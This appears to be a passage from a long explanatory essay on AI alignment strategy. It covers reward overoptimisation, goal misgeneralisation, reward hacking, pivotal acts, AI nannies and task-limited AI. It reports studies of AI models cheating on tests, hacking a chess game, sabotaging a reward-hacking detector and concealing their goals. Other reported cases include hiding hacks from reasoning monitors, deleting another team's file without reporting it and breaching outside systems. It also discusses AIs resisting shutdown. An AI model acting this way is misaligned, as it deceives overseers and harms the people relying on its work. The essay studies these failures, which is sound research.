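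With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, true reward peaks at 2.5 when *d* = 5 and is back to zero at *d* = 10. But reaching *d* = 5 would take about 200 billion answers, so nobody would get that far by this method. If a worse reward model had *b* = 0.25, the peak would come at *d* = 2, or about 150 answers:

| Answers to choose from | *d* | True reward if *b* = 0.1 | True reward if *b* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
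| 10 | 1.18 | 1.04 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.84 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 2.16 | 0.66 |

Gao and colleagues found the curve using up to 1,000 answers. It then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000, but applying it to larger numbers is extrapolation.

For reinforcement learning, which a team would be more likely to use, the curve was R(d) = d(a − b log d). Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy for the same gain, so a distance limit that suits best-of-*n* is a poor guide to a safe limit for reinforcement learning. Penalising the model for moving away from its starting policy had the same effect as stopping early, and gave no more true reward at any given distance. Larger language models didn't over-optimise noticeably more than smaller ones, which is mildly reassuring, though the largest had only 6 billion parameters.

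These results are from 2022, on models that are now very old, but the pattern has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a model on people's preferences without a separate reward model. The curve found for reinforcement learning also fits these methods when GPT-4's judgments are treated as the truth. Correcting for answer length didn't fix the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

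A team might hope to escape by collecting far more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that this helps less than one would expect. They used a judge with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Their theory puts the largest possible gain at roughly

σ√(2 min{K, log(pM)}),

where M is the number of comparisons, K is the divergence that the team allows, σ is how much answers vary in quality, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given question. If p is close to 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the ceiling by only about 40%. The best true reward in their experiments followed the same slow growth, even when random noise had changed a third of the labels. The formula also suggests when to stop, because letting K grow beyond about log(pM) adds risk and no benefit.

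Neither Gao's team nor Aouad's used human judges. Over-optimisation against real people could be worse, because they can be threatened or made drunk, unlike a reward model. The team training the AI should still be able to detect it early by regularly asking new judges to score the AI's latest behaviour and comparing their scores with the reward model's.

### The nearest plan nobody has forbidden

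Suppose the team forbids the AI to get the judge drunk, so the AI puts a sleeping pill in the judge's coffee. If the team then forbids drugs, the AI keeps the judge up all night. Each new plan is the nearest unblocked strategy, the harmful plan closest to those already forbidden. Armstrong expected this from any AI that simply maximised its reward while avoiding a list of bad examples. The team would never finish the list, and some of the plans on it would be too dangerous to think about.

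AI systems already do something similar when they can't succeed honestly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) describes an experiment in which Palisade Research told models to win a game against Stockfish, a chess engine they couldn't beat. OpenAI's o3 never won fairly and hacked the game in 88% of its runs, sometimes by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of its 123 runs.

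Armstrong replies that this looks much less hopeless as a learning problem. A program trained on enough photographs of cats can recognise a cat that isn't very close to any of them. Likewise, an AI trained on enough examples of bad behaviour should recognise a new kind. If it can't, it has overfitted, which means it has learned the details of its examples but not what they have in common. Researchers have many ways to reduce overfitting.

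He then points out a weakness in his own answer. If all the photographs are of black cats, nobody knows how the program will classify a white one. Good behaviour is a small region in a space with many dimensions, and the team's bad examples don't surround it because they vary only in the few ways the team thought of. For example, if an episode has thirty yes/no features and the bad examples vary only ten of them, then even if they include every combination of those ten, they cover only 1,024 of more than a billion possible cases, or about one in a million. The AI would have no evidence about the other twenty features. Armstrong's general properties of bad behaviour are meant to fill some of this gap.

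An AI that maximises a learned reward also searches for plans that score well, including some that the reward model scores well by mistake, whereas nobody searches for the photograph most likely to fool a cat detector. If the reward model wrongly approves one bad plan in 10,000, an AI that considers 100,000 bad plans will find about ten that the model approves. A reward model can therefore be very accurate on typical episodes and still fail on the one that the AI picks. This makes Armstrong's method look more useful for an AI that considers a few ordinary plans than for one that searches widely, and it is a good reason to limit the search.

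A team would probably see its first unblocked strategies within weeks, when the weaker AI acts out its bad examples. This helps as long as people can still recognise each new trick. If the tricks seem to stop, either the AI has learned the boundary or it has moved on to tricks the team can't recognise.

### Running past the coin

An AI can also learn the wrong goal and still pass every test in training, because that goal leads to the same behaviour there as the right one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts on the left, avoids obstacles and collects a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the character still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin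 and ran to the end.

The researchers saw the same kind of failure in other games. An agent trained to find a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent was rewarded for opening chests, which needed keys. In training there were twice as many chests as keys. When tested with more keys than chests, it often collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were worthless.

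In these games, the reward always went to the right behaviour, but the agents still learned something else. Emergency reward learning could fail in the same way even if every label were correct.

Armstrong later worked on this problem himself. In Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, an agent trained on the usual levels and then explored 50 levels with the coin in new places, without getting any reward. From this it produced two possible goals, which corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end. It could pursue both, or it could show a person a picture of each and ask which was correct. The researchers then tested it on 50,000 new levels:

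| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right regardless | 55.5% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.1% |
| Pursues both possible goals | 65.4% |
| Asks one question, then pursues the chosen goal | 71.7% |

An agent that only moves right often bumps into the coin, so only the gains above 55.5% matter. The ordinary agent gained under 4 percentage points, the agent that pursued both goals gained about 10, and the agent that asked a question gained about 16. A team would need a very similar question for the strawberry, where one label on the ninth episode would decide between Rule A and Rule B.

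The agent still missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The algorithm is also proprietary, so it is hard for an outside team to use. The agent also had to explore the new levels first, which is easy in a video game, but nobody can find out which goals fit by letting an AI explore situations in which it could take over the world.

An easier fix is to vary the training environment, if the team knows what to vary. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels helped greatly. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication at DeepMind, found that agents could cope with a coin anywhere in the level after training with coins only in the rightmost fifth. But in one of Langosco's mazes, the agent kept relying on the goal's location until the goal could appear across quite a large region. Someone also has to suspect that the coin's position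 matters, and a team may not think to vary something that has always stayed the same in its own laboratory.

### When cheating spreads

Reward hacking can also change how a model behaves on tasks unrelated to the reward. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, such as making a program exit early and report success. They then used reinforcement learning to train the model on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training programme, choosing ones they knew a model could cheat on.

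The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point it got worse on all the tests of other misbehaviour. When asked about its goals, it reasoned about concealing its true ones in about half of its answers. When asked to help write a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved as an agent.

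A simple fix was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated just as much, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. It seems that a model learns to be a rule-breaker when it cheats against instructions, and that giving it permission mostly limits what it learns to how to cheat.

The researchers deliberately made cheating likely, so these figures don't measure how often this happens by accident. But the spread doesn't seem to be a fluke. An Anthropic study from August 2026 also found that models that learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

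This matters for Armstrong's extreme examples, because the weaker AI that acts them out gets a reward for tricking the judge. If the team also trains the AI on that reward, the AI may become generally hostile. It would be safer to use a model that isn't being trained, tell it that the tricks are part of an exercise, and never build anything else from it.

### Cheating that leaves no trace in the reasoning

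The previous section's recipe for the strawberry task had a language model read a record of each episode and penalise signs of interference. If the record includes the AI's written reasoning, the AI may learn to interfere without mentioning it.

In a Google training run, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning as well. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, report that open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes Google's safety report as saying that signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, and that in a similar run where the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before. It was a small run and not part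 of any product, but the comparison makes it fairly clear that the penalty was the cause.

Suppose the model started with 100 hacks, 11 of which it didn't mention, and the total rose by 26%. It would end with 126 hacks, 46 of them unmentioned. Anyone who counted only the hacks the model mentioned would see a fall from 89 to 80, and might conclude that the training was working. Google gives the incident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning. A team should also avoid penalising reasoning, and should let the judge that sets the reward see only what the AI did.

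### How often current models cheat

The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on hacking exercises in July 2026. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Cheating rates ranged from 7.8% of attempts for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*). Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked systems outside the exercise. A configuration error made one task impossible, and the model working on it kept trying until it ran code on an outside internet service and set off an alarm.

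More recent figures vary widely. In December 2026, Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. It includes a reward-hacking test that measures how often each of 20 models cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

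| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The highest rate is almost eighty times the lowest, so the choice of starting model could matter more than anything a team does with its labels. The UK institute also thinks how much a model cheats depends heavily on its training, not only on its ability. That is encouraging because it means developers can reduce cheating without making models less capable.

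But a 0.8% rate still means eight cheats in a thousand runs. If the team's training rewards those cheats, cheating will become more common, so a low rate before the emergency is weak evidence that the rate will be low after a few months of rushed training.

Steven Byrnes expects the problem to grow as developers rely more on reward training. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he argues that language models have so far got most of their abilities by imitating people, and that decent habits mostly came with them. Training on reward for correct answers selects whatever succeeds, including lying and cheating. Rewarding nice behaviour doesn't reverse this, because a model that is nice gets the same reward as one that will be nice until it has a chance to do something else. The best rates on Gray Swan's list suggest that developers can keep visible cheating low in models that have had plenty of reward training,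 but they don't show which of these two kinds of model the developers have trained.

### Checks that take weeks

The quickest check is to have new judges watch the AI's highest-scoring episodes every few days, with a clear view of everything it does. If the judges' scores fall while the reward model's rise, the team should go back to an earlier copy of the AI. The check catches over-optimisation, but it misses any trick that also fools the new judges.

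The team can test Armstrong's reply about overfitting by leaving one kind of bad behaviour out of the training data at a time. It could train the reward model without examples of threats, check whether the model still penalises them, and then do the same for bribery and tampering. A model that fails on these known kinds of cheating will very probably fail on others. Even if it passes, it may still miss kinds that nobody on the team has imagined.

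The team can measure cheating directly by planting loopholes in ordinary tasks and checking what happened to the files, the judge and the button. If the AI cheats once in a thousand runs, about 3,000 runs give a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. The team would probably miss rarer cheating, and cheating by a model that could tell when it was being tested.

A person or a model has to read the records of all those runs. The US standards agency NIST used an AI tool to search old test records for cheating and had people confirm every successful case that it reported. It warns that the tool may still have missed some, and people who check only what the tool flagged won't find those. Its AI centre, CAISI, advises other evaluators to actively look for cheating. It is also worth asking the model whether it cheated, though a denial is much weaker evidence than a confession, and reading its reasoning.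 Both checks take little effort, but the UK institute found that both miss some cheating.

A newer method might give earlier warning. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) offers a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. A team that already knew which trait to measure could then change the training before the trait spread.

Finally, the team should change one feature of the AI's surroundings at a time, such as the room, the judge, the position of the plate, or the wording of the task. This would find mistakes like the one in CoinRun, as long as somebody thinks of the right feature. The hardest change to test is an increase in the AI's own power. The team can tell an AI that nobody could stop it now, but the AI may not believe it, and the team can't safely make it true.

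## What counts as a pivotal act and how capable the AI must be

MIRI's plan eventually requires the AI to do something that nobody else can stop. How powerful the AI must be depends on which acts count as pivotal, and Yudkowsky sets a strict standard for that.

### A guarded definition

On Arbital, Yudkowsky defines pivotal acts as actions that "will make a large positive difference a billion years later". The definition excludes actions that matter a great deal now but do not change the long-run future.

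Yudkowsky calls "pivotal act" a guarded term because he expects people to stretch it. Suppose an applicant for an AI safety grant would rather write about driverless lorries and unemployment, because anyone can be sure of finishing such a paper. To justify the grant, the applicant can argue that unemployment slows growth, that slow growth makes countries more hostile, and that hostility makes an AI arms race harder to avoid. Each step may be true, but growth depends on so many other things that the paper would hardly affect the outcome. Yudkowsky distrusts any argument that an idea helps by adding a little to a large pool, such as economic growth or mathematical progress.

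The term "pivotal act" appeared on Arbital in 2015 but caught on only after MIRI published a series of conversations in 2021, according to *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*. At first, "pivotal" also covered disasters. Researchers had no precise term for winning moves, so by late 2021 they used "pivotal act" only for good events and called the disasters existential catastrophes.

Many people still pick up the term "pivotal act" from context and apply it to anything that would delay AGI by a few years or decades. One reply to that post points out that a delay can count if there is a second plan to turn it into lasting safety. If the second plan needs six years, a five-year delay may achieve nothing. So a team can't tell whether a delay is pivotal until it knows how long the rest of the work will take.

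### Which events qualify

Yudkowsky compares the future to a deck of cards. The aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad, and cards are dealt until an ace turns up or some other card ends the game. Chess programs and voice assistants are ordinary cards, and dealing any number of them leaves the aces in the deck. A card that changed the aces from 10% red to 90% red would be pivotal. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% would be welcome, but Yudkowsky wouldn't call it pivotal.

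| Event | Pivotal? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An AI copies fifty researchers into software and runs them 10,000 times faster | Yes | They get centuries to work on alignment, and nobody else would have supplied them |
| The best enhanced people become much smarter than anyone alive today | Yes | They could solve problems that nobody can solve now |
| A limited AI prevents all hostile superintelligences, perhaps only for a time | Yes | No black ace can turn up while this lasts |
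| A world government closely monitors dangerous technology | Borderline | It might stop the dealing, or it might miss a project |
| Gene therapy brings everyone up to an IQ of at least 120 | Borderline | There are many more able people, but nobody smarter than today's smartest |
| An expensive treatment adds 5 IQ points, unreliably in very smart people | No | It adds a little to a large pool |
| Someone cures cancer or proves the Riemann hypothesis | No | The alignment problem is where it was |
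| Driverless cars malfunction and kill many pedestrians | No | It is a tragedy, but people recover from it |

Yudkowsky doesn't explain the borderline cases, so the reasons given beside them are guesses. The fifty researchers are the most instructive example. They might fail to solve alignment, but they still count as pivotal because their arrival would change everyone's best strategy.

A commenter on *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* would drop the term "pivotal act" because it draws an artificial line between acts that count and acts that don't, and encourages people to look for something heroic. The commenter points to nuclear power stations, which engineers make safe with many layers of protection, each of which stops some failures from spreading.

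Some arithmetic supports this objection. To move from a 90% chance of a black ace to a 10% chance, people could use one pivotal act, or they could use 43 independent measures that each remove 5% of the remaining risk:

0.9 × 0.95⁴³ ≈ 0.10.

None of the 43 measures would be pivotal. But they add up only if they don't all fail for the same reason, and a measure that depends on developers' cooperation fails wherever a developer refuses. Another commenter replied that general lessons about complex systems are a poor guide to an event as new as AGI. That is fair, but AGI's novelty is equally a reason to doubt confident claims that only one large act would be enough. For a team with six months, the term "pivotal act" is most useful for checking whether its plan ends the danger or only makes things slightly better.

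### Two gauges of power

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is melting all GPUs, the processors used to train AI. In *AGI Ruin* he says he isn't proposing this, which lets him discuss how powerful the AI must be without defending a particular act. He thinks melting all GPUs would take slightly more power than a pivotal act needs, and that aligning an AI to do it would be needlessly hard because the AI would have to work all over a complicated world. He also thinks every pivotal act he knows of is outside what people will seriously discuss in politics.

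Yudkowsky uses shutting down all the world's GPUs as a marker of how capable the AI must be. When somebody proposes an alignment method, he asks whether it could align a system able to do this, and many methods turn out to apply only to much weaker systems. Emergency learning has trouble here because its labels come from a thousand or more episodes in a room with a judge and a strawberry, and nobody gets a thousand practice attempts at something the whole world would notice. Yudkowsky doesn't name an easier act that would be enough, so nobody can check how much the marker overestimates the capability needed.

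His other gauge is much harder than Armstrong's task of moving a strawberry onto a plate. The AI must put two strawberries on a plate, identical at the level of cells but not necessarily of molecules, and then do nothing else. *A central AI alignment problem*, by Nate Soares of MIRI, explains what each part tests. Copying the cells requires a very capable AI, since no existing technology can do it. Getting the AI to copy a strawberry, rather than do any number of other things, shows that people can direct it. If it then stops, it is probably corrigible, or else it has an unusually good grasp of what people mean by doing nothing.

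An AI that passed the strawberry task could presumably invent other new technologies on request, which is roughly what MIRI wants from its limited AI. But a real pivotal act could require abilities that the task doesn't test, because rival laboratories and governments might resist. It could also require less capability than the task does, if there is some way to stop dangerous AI without biology.

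### Acute risk, then a stable period

MIRI arrived at its plan in 2017 by starting from a good long-run future and working backwards. It concluded that a stable period would have to come first, in which people could improve their judgement and solve alignment fully. Anyone who rushed to settle the best possible future would probably get it badly wrong. Before the stable period can begin, somebody has to end the acute risk period, the time in which AGI could cause an existential catastrophe. This step is the pivotal act, and it only has to secure time to think about the long-run future. MIRI expected it to take new technology, which a task-directed AI would help to develop.

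The acute risk period also sets a deadline for the act. Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do the same. A team that got its AI working in month six would have at most two years to use it.

MIRI used "minimal aligned AGI" to mean an aligned AI with no more capabilities than the job requires. Some people read it as "minimally aligned", as if MIRI were recommending a weak system in place of careful safety work. *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that developers should make safety their top priority and also keep capabilities to a minimum. A good plan should work, or at least fail safely, even if the system turns out much smarter than they intended.

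The case for minimal capabilities can be shown with a simple calculation. If each capability carried an independent 5% chance of a fatal alignment mistake, the chance of avoiding any such mistake would be 77% for an AI with five capabilities and 36% for one with twenty. Nobody knows the real figures, but for any fixed chance of a mistake, the chance of avoiding them all falls with each added capability.

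The same post also clarifies that MIRI did not plan to build the AGI itself. MIRI's list of steps described what it would be least surprised to see if things went well. One reader asked which technologies could end the acute risk period and guessed brain emulation and intelligence enhancement. In reply to an earlier question, MIRI had said that some of these topics were sensitive and that it had repeatedly failed to word its thoughts in a way it felt comfortable publishing. A team that adopted the plan would thus know the order of the steps but not the most important detail, which technology to use to end the acute risk period.

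### The AI nanny

The idea of building an AI to hold off other dangerous technology is older than the term "pivotal act". In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a system somewhat smarter than people that would watch over the world while they worked out how to reach a good Singularity, a transformation of everything by much greater intelligence. The system would have worldwide surveillance and a very large number of robots. It would stop people from developing technologies that threatened its work, help to abolish disease and scarcity, and hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years. Goertzel says he has no idea what would happen after that, and that this is the whole point. The journal version, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), also considers a nanny that prevents the Singularity forever.

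Goertzel argues from five premises:

1. Nobody can halt technological progress.
2. Progress lets small groups do more and more damage with less and less skill and money.
3. People are becoming less able to monitor all this themselves.
4. A nanny is much easier to build than an AI that could be relied on to bring about a good Singularity.
5. A permanent ban on new technology would be undesirable.

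Critics attack the fourth premise. According to the wiki entry *Nanny AI*, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested that a safe nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a fully friendly AI. Goertzel answers part of this objection. He thinks the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals fixed while it rewrites itself into something far more intelligent, and his nanny would have strong inhibitions against rewriting itself. But somebody would still have to specify its goals, which include avoiding anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. Goertzel would instruct the nanny to stay open to the possibility that it has misunderstood its goals, but he admits that it could misunderstand this instruction too.

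He also rejects the argument that any AI would seek power, because he thinks it applies only to AIs competing with equals, and the nanny would have none. This seems hasty, since Russell's point that machines would try to avoid being switched off applies whenever a person can switch them off, even if there is no rival AI.

The nanny AI has a much bigger job than an AI built for a pivotal act. It has to make good decisions about the whole world for up to two centuries, whereas MIRI's AI finishes a task and stops. It also has to be as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes, and nobody has tested control over anything that intelligent.

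Alexey Turchin tries to fix this by making the nanny less intelligent. Turchin's *First human upload as AI Nanny* argues that a superintelligent nanny would bring back all the control problems it was supposed to avoid. Turchin prefers a human mind copied into software, or some working model of one. It would have human values and common sense, stay at human-level intelligence, and find its own messy program very hard to improve. Since nobody can copy a mind yet, Turchin thinks the most likely version is a government agency, such as America's National Security Agency, using narrow AI for monitoring. In *Plan B in AI Safety approach*, nuclear powers agree to the arrangement, and the first upload might act as a "virtual tzar".

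Turchin admits that an upload could still get depressed, become corrupt or resent its position. Turchin also guesses that running an upload 1,000 times faster would improve its performance by only about the logarithm of 1,000, which is 3 or 7 depending on the base. By the same rule, a speed-up of 10,000 would make the fifty researchers described on Arbital only 4 to 9 times better. They would still have eight centuries for every month outside, but if Turchin is right, they would get much less done in that time than the speed-up suggests.

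### Why a weak pivotal act may not exist

Goertzel's nanny could probably stop other AI but might be impossible to control, while Turchin's is easier to control but gets most of its strength from a nuclear superpower. Yudkowsky thinks that every proposal ends up with one of these problems. Anyone can build something perfectly safe, and his examples include a sponge and a rock with "2 + 2 = 4" painted on it. A weak pivotal act would be one that an AI could perform while still too weak to be dangerous. His argument in *AGI Ruin* that no such act exists comes down to three premises:

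1. Somebody has to stop all the other developers from building an AI that destroys the world, and soon.
2. An AI strong enough to do this is strong enough to be dangerous.
3. An AI weak enough to be safe either can't do it, or could do it only in a way that people could manage today without AI.

If all three are true, a team can't avoid the alignment problem by choosing an AI with modest capabilities. The team can still perform a pivotal act, but only with a system that could kill everyone if the team made a mistake.

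The commenter who favours layers of protection thinks the world could get through without any single decisive event. As AI becomes more powerful, developers may want alignment for their own reasons, because a system that does what its users intend is a better product. This would reduce the number of careless developers, but the premise that somebody has to stop everyone else could hold even if only one remained. It would be false if defence were easy enough to limit the damage from one badly built AGI, and nobody has shown whether it is. An agreement could also stop dangerous projects, an approach MIRI itself had made a priority by the time of its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*.

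Yudkowsky argues that any AI strong enough for a pivotal act is also dangerous, because abilities generalise. Nobody can build a system that knows how to drive red cars but not blue ones, and an AI that can invent the technology for a pivotal act can presumably invent other things. Soares adds that good behaviour may not generalise in the same way. In his example, a team successfully trains an AI in video games to accept being switched off. The AI then becomes far more general, and its skills carry over to the real world, but its willingness to be switched off does not. He argues that the lessons that make an AI competent reinforce each other, because mistakes lead to failure, but nothing similar pulls its goals towards what people want.

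Soares's main evidence is evolution, which selected people for having children and produced people who invented contraception. As one commenter replied, any alignment method that works will exploit some difference between evolution and engineering, so we can't use the comparison alone to tell a good method from a bad one. Unlike evolution, engineers can look ahead and change the training when they see a problem coming.

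The second premise also treats strength as a single quantity, with a level above which AI becomes dangerous, but real systems are strong at some things and weak at others. A chess program plays far better than any person and threatens nobody, so the premise can't be that superhuman ability is always dangerous. Yudkowsky needs the narrower claim that the abilities required for a pivotal act, such as inventing new technology and predicting how the world will respond, are dangerous. This is plausible, but it depends on the act, and he doesn't say which would be easiest.

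**Is everything safe either useless or unnecessary?** The third premise is the weakest. Yudkowsky reasons that if people could carry out a pivotal act themselves, they would already be doing it, and that they can't because other people of equal ability oppose them. But people also leave work undone when they know how to do it but it takes too many of them. Fifty researchers working for eight centuries would put in about 40,000 years of work, none of which would need superhuman ability on any given day. Watching every large data centre in the world may be another such job. An AI no smarter than a competent person could make this kind of work possible if it were cheap and available in millions of copies.

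Yudkowsky answers that people would have to trust the AI's work, and he believes that no AI output is both powerful enough to save the world and simple enough for people to check. This would be a strong argument against using AI for alignment research, since a flaw in a theory may be very hard to see.

He also sounds more confident in his later writing. On Arbital, he allowed that a reader might think of a spectacularly clever use for a very restricted AI tomorrow, in which case MIRI would make it a high priority. In 2022, he wrote that weak pivotal acts do not exist. His essay does not prove this. People who badly wanted to find one searched for a long time and failed, which is decent evidence, but they were a small group with similar ideas, and they searched before anyone had AI that could do most office work.

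### Mathematics as a test case

Mathematics is the natural place to look for an exception, because a computer can check a proof even if its author is untrustworthy. Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, an unfinished dialogue, explores this idea. Alice wants an AI that only answers questions, and Bob keeps finding ways it could do harm, such as manipulating the people who read its answers or steering them with a single yes or no. Alice keeps adding restrictions until the AI can only use the standard axioms of mathematics to prove theorems that people have chosen in advance. A verifier checks the proof, and people see only whether it is valid.

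Bob agrees that this might be safe but says it is now useless. Alice suggests asking about the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Bob asks how that would save the world. He grants that such an AI could advance some fields of mathematics by decades, but thinks MIRI's own field would gain "maybe a week or a month". MIRI's researchers spend most of their time working out which theorems they want, and very little proving them. If the AI also suggested the theorems, it would be useful again, but it could slip something dangerous into them.

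A commenter on the page noticed that the yes-or-no restriction is less limiting than it seems, because people can get a full solution by asking whether there is one that starts with 1, then whether there is one that starts with 11, and so on. A thousand-digit binary answer takes about a thousand questions. But people still have to state the problem precisely. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI*, a reply to *AGI Ruin* that is more optimistic about such systems, also accepts that proving theorems would not be pivotal by itself.

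AI work in 2026 came close to testing the dialogue's prediction. Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026) reported that by May, five leading journals had accepted proofs by the start-up Axiom Math's system, in articles written by people. The system writes its proofs in a formal language called Lean. As in Alice's design, people choose the problem and a computer can check the proof, but here people can also read it.

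So far, Yudkowsky and Bob look right. Mathematicians got new proofs, but the race to build AGI continued under the same conditions. Important mathematics can take years to become useful, while a pivotal act is supposed to change the situation before rivals catch up. Proving harder theorems wouldn't refute Bob's objection either, since he had already granted that some fields might jump decades ahead.

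Bob's estimate of a week or a month may be too low for alignment research as a whole. If the faulty theorem behind prover-estimator debate was false as first stated, an AI trying to prove it in Lean might have exposed the problem within days instead of thirteen months. But that would still only add to a larger pool of research, and Yudkowsky's definition of a pivotal act is meant to exclude such contributions.

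The more ambitious hope is to have the AI prove that its own plans are safe. *Provably safe systems* (2023) proposes requiring an AI, even one that nobody understands, to supply a safety proof with every action it recommends. People could check the proof on cheap, reliable hardware, whatever the AI's goals. If this worked, it would refute Yudkowsky's claim that nobody can check an output powerful enough to matter, and the third premise of his argument would be false.

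The hard part is stating what the AI has to prove. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, warns that a checker guarantees only the formal statement it receives, so a mistake in translating from ordinary language can produce a valid proof of the wrong theorem. Axios reports that Axiom's system does this translation itself. For a conjecture in pure mathematics, experts can check the formal statement by reading it. For the strawberry task, somebody would have to define "and do nothing else" mathematically, along with enough physics and biology to predict the effects of the AI's actions. Soares thinks that trying to get provable guarantees about AGI is "silly". That seems too dismissive for small, precise claims, such as that a program meets its specification, but no pivotal act on Yudkowsky's list can be stated nearly so precisely.

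No superhuman skill in a single field has been pivotal yet. Chess and Go programs changed their games, and leading journals now accept AI's proofs, but neither affected who could build AGI or how safely. AI research is the field most likely to be different, because progress there contributes directly to building AGI. METR estimates that Anthropic is already progressing at twice its historical rate, which gives some idea of the effect. Such a speedup brings pivotal developments sooner without changing whether they are good or bad, unless developers put a good part of the extra research into alignment.

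## How to build an AI limited to one task

A team that wants a pivotal act needs an AI strong enough to perform it and a way to keep that AI from doing anything else. MIRI prefers a task-directed system, which takes an order of limited scope, carries it out with limited effort, and stops. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* contrasts this with a "sovereign", an AI that pursues long-term goals on its own judgement. Arbital's usual test case is an order to paint all the cars on Earth pink. The AI should do only that, and not go on to fill the universe with pink cars.

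A limited job helps because the AI can stop to ask questions and people have to describe only the job, not everything they value. By Arbital's modest estimate, these limits might turn an "impossibly difficult" problem into an "insanely difficult" one. They also create a new danger, since whoever owns an obedient AI will be tempted to misuse it for as long as it runs.

The most complete list of parts for such an AI comes from a work of fiction, *corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*, set in a world Yudkowsky invented. The people of that world work out the theory in advance so that they can build a limited AI quickly if they have to. They don't build one as a precaution, because they think anyone who builds a bomb should expect it to explode.

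### A job that ends

Suppose a team tells an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it isn't. When the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, it can still raise its expected score by 0.0009 by becoming 99.99% sure. So it keeps fetching water, and the workshop floods. To prevent this, the team can specify how long the cauldron has to stay full and count any probability above 99% as complete success, so that the broom gains nothing by adding more water after that point.

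Limiting an AI's goal does not necessarily limit how its parts work. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* warns that some part of the AI might still try to improve its use of memory "as far as possible", which is an open-ended goal. The dath ilan rules therefore limit every part of the AI. Each part lists only ten members of a category rather than trying to list them all, and stops thinking about a problem after a fixed time, such as five minutes. Engineers can follow these rules in code they write themselves, but imposing them on a neural network is much harder because nobody designed its inner parts.

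A team would also do better to give its AI a job that can be finished, such as designing a machine that can scan a brain, than one that never ends, such as making sure that nobody builds unsafe AI. The team itself would take responsibility for what happens after the job is done.

### Few side effects

It is hard to list every bad side effect, so the team could penalise large side effects in general. Probably the best-developed way to do this is attainable utility preservation, from Alexander Turner and colleagues. Engineers choose some goals that have nothing to do with the job, and the AI loses points whenever an action changes how well it could achieve them:

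penalty(a) = λ × the average of |Vᵢ(a) − Vᵢ(nothing)|,

where Vᵢ(a) is how well the AI could achieve goal *i* after action *a*, Vᵢ(nothing) is how well it could achieve it after doing nothing, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Smashing a vase makes a few goals harder to achieve. Seizing a power station makes nearly all of them easier. Both count against the AI, so the penalty discourages it from gaining power even though nobody has had to define power.

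An AI can get around the impact penalty in at least one known way, by building a powerful helper while keeping its own abilities the same. Minimizing impact also causes trouble. An AI might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient dies anyway, because a living patient changes the world more. The dath ilan answer is to cap the penalty and to allow any effect that nearly every ordinary way of doing the job would have.

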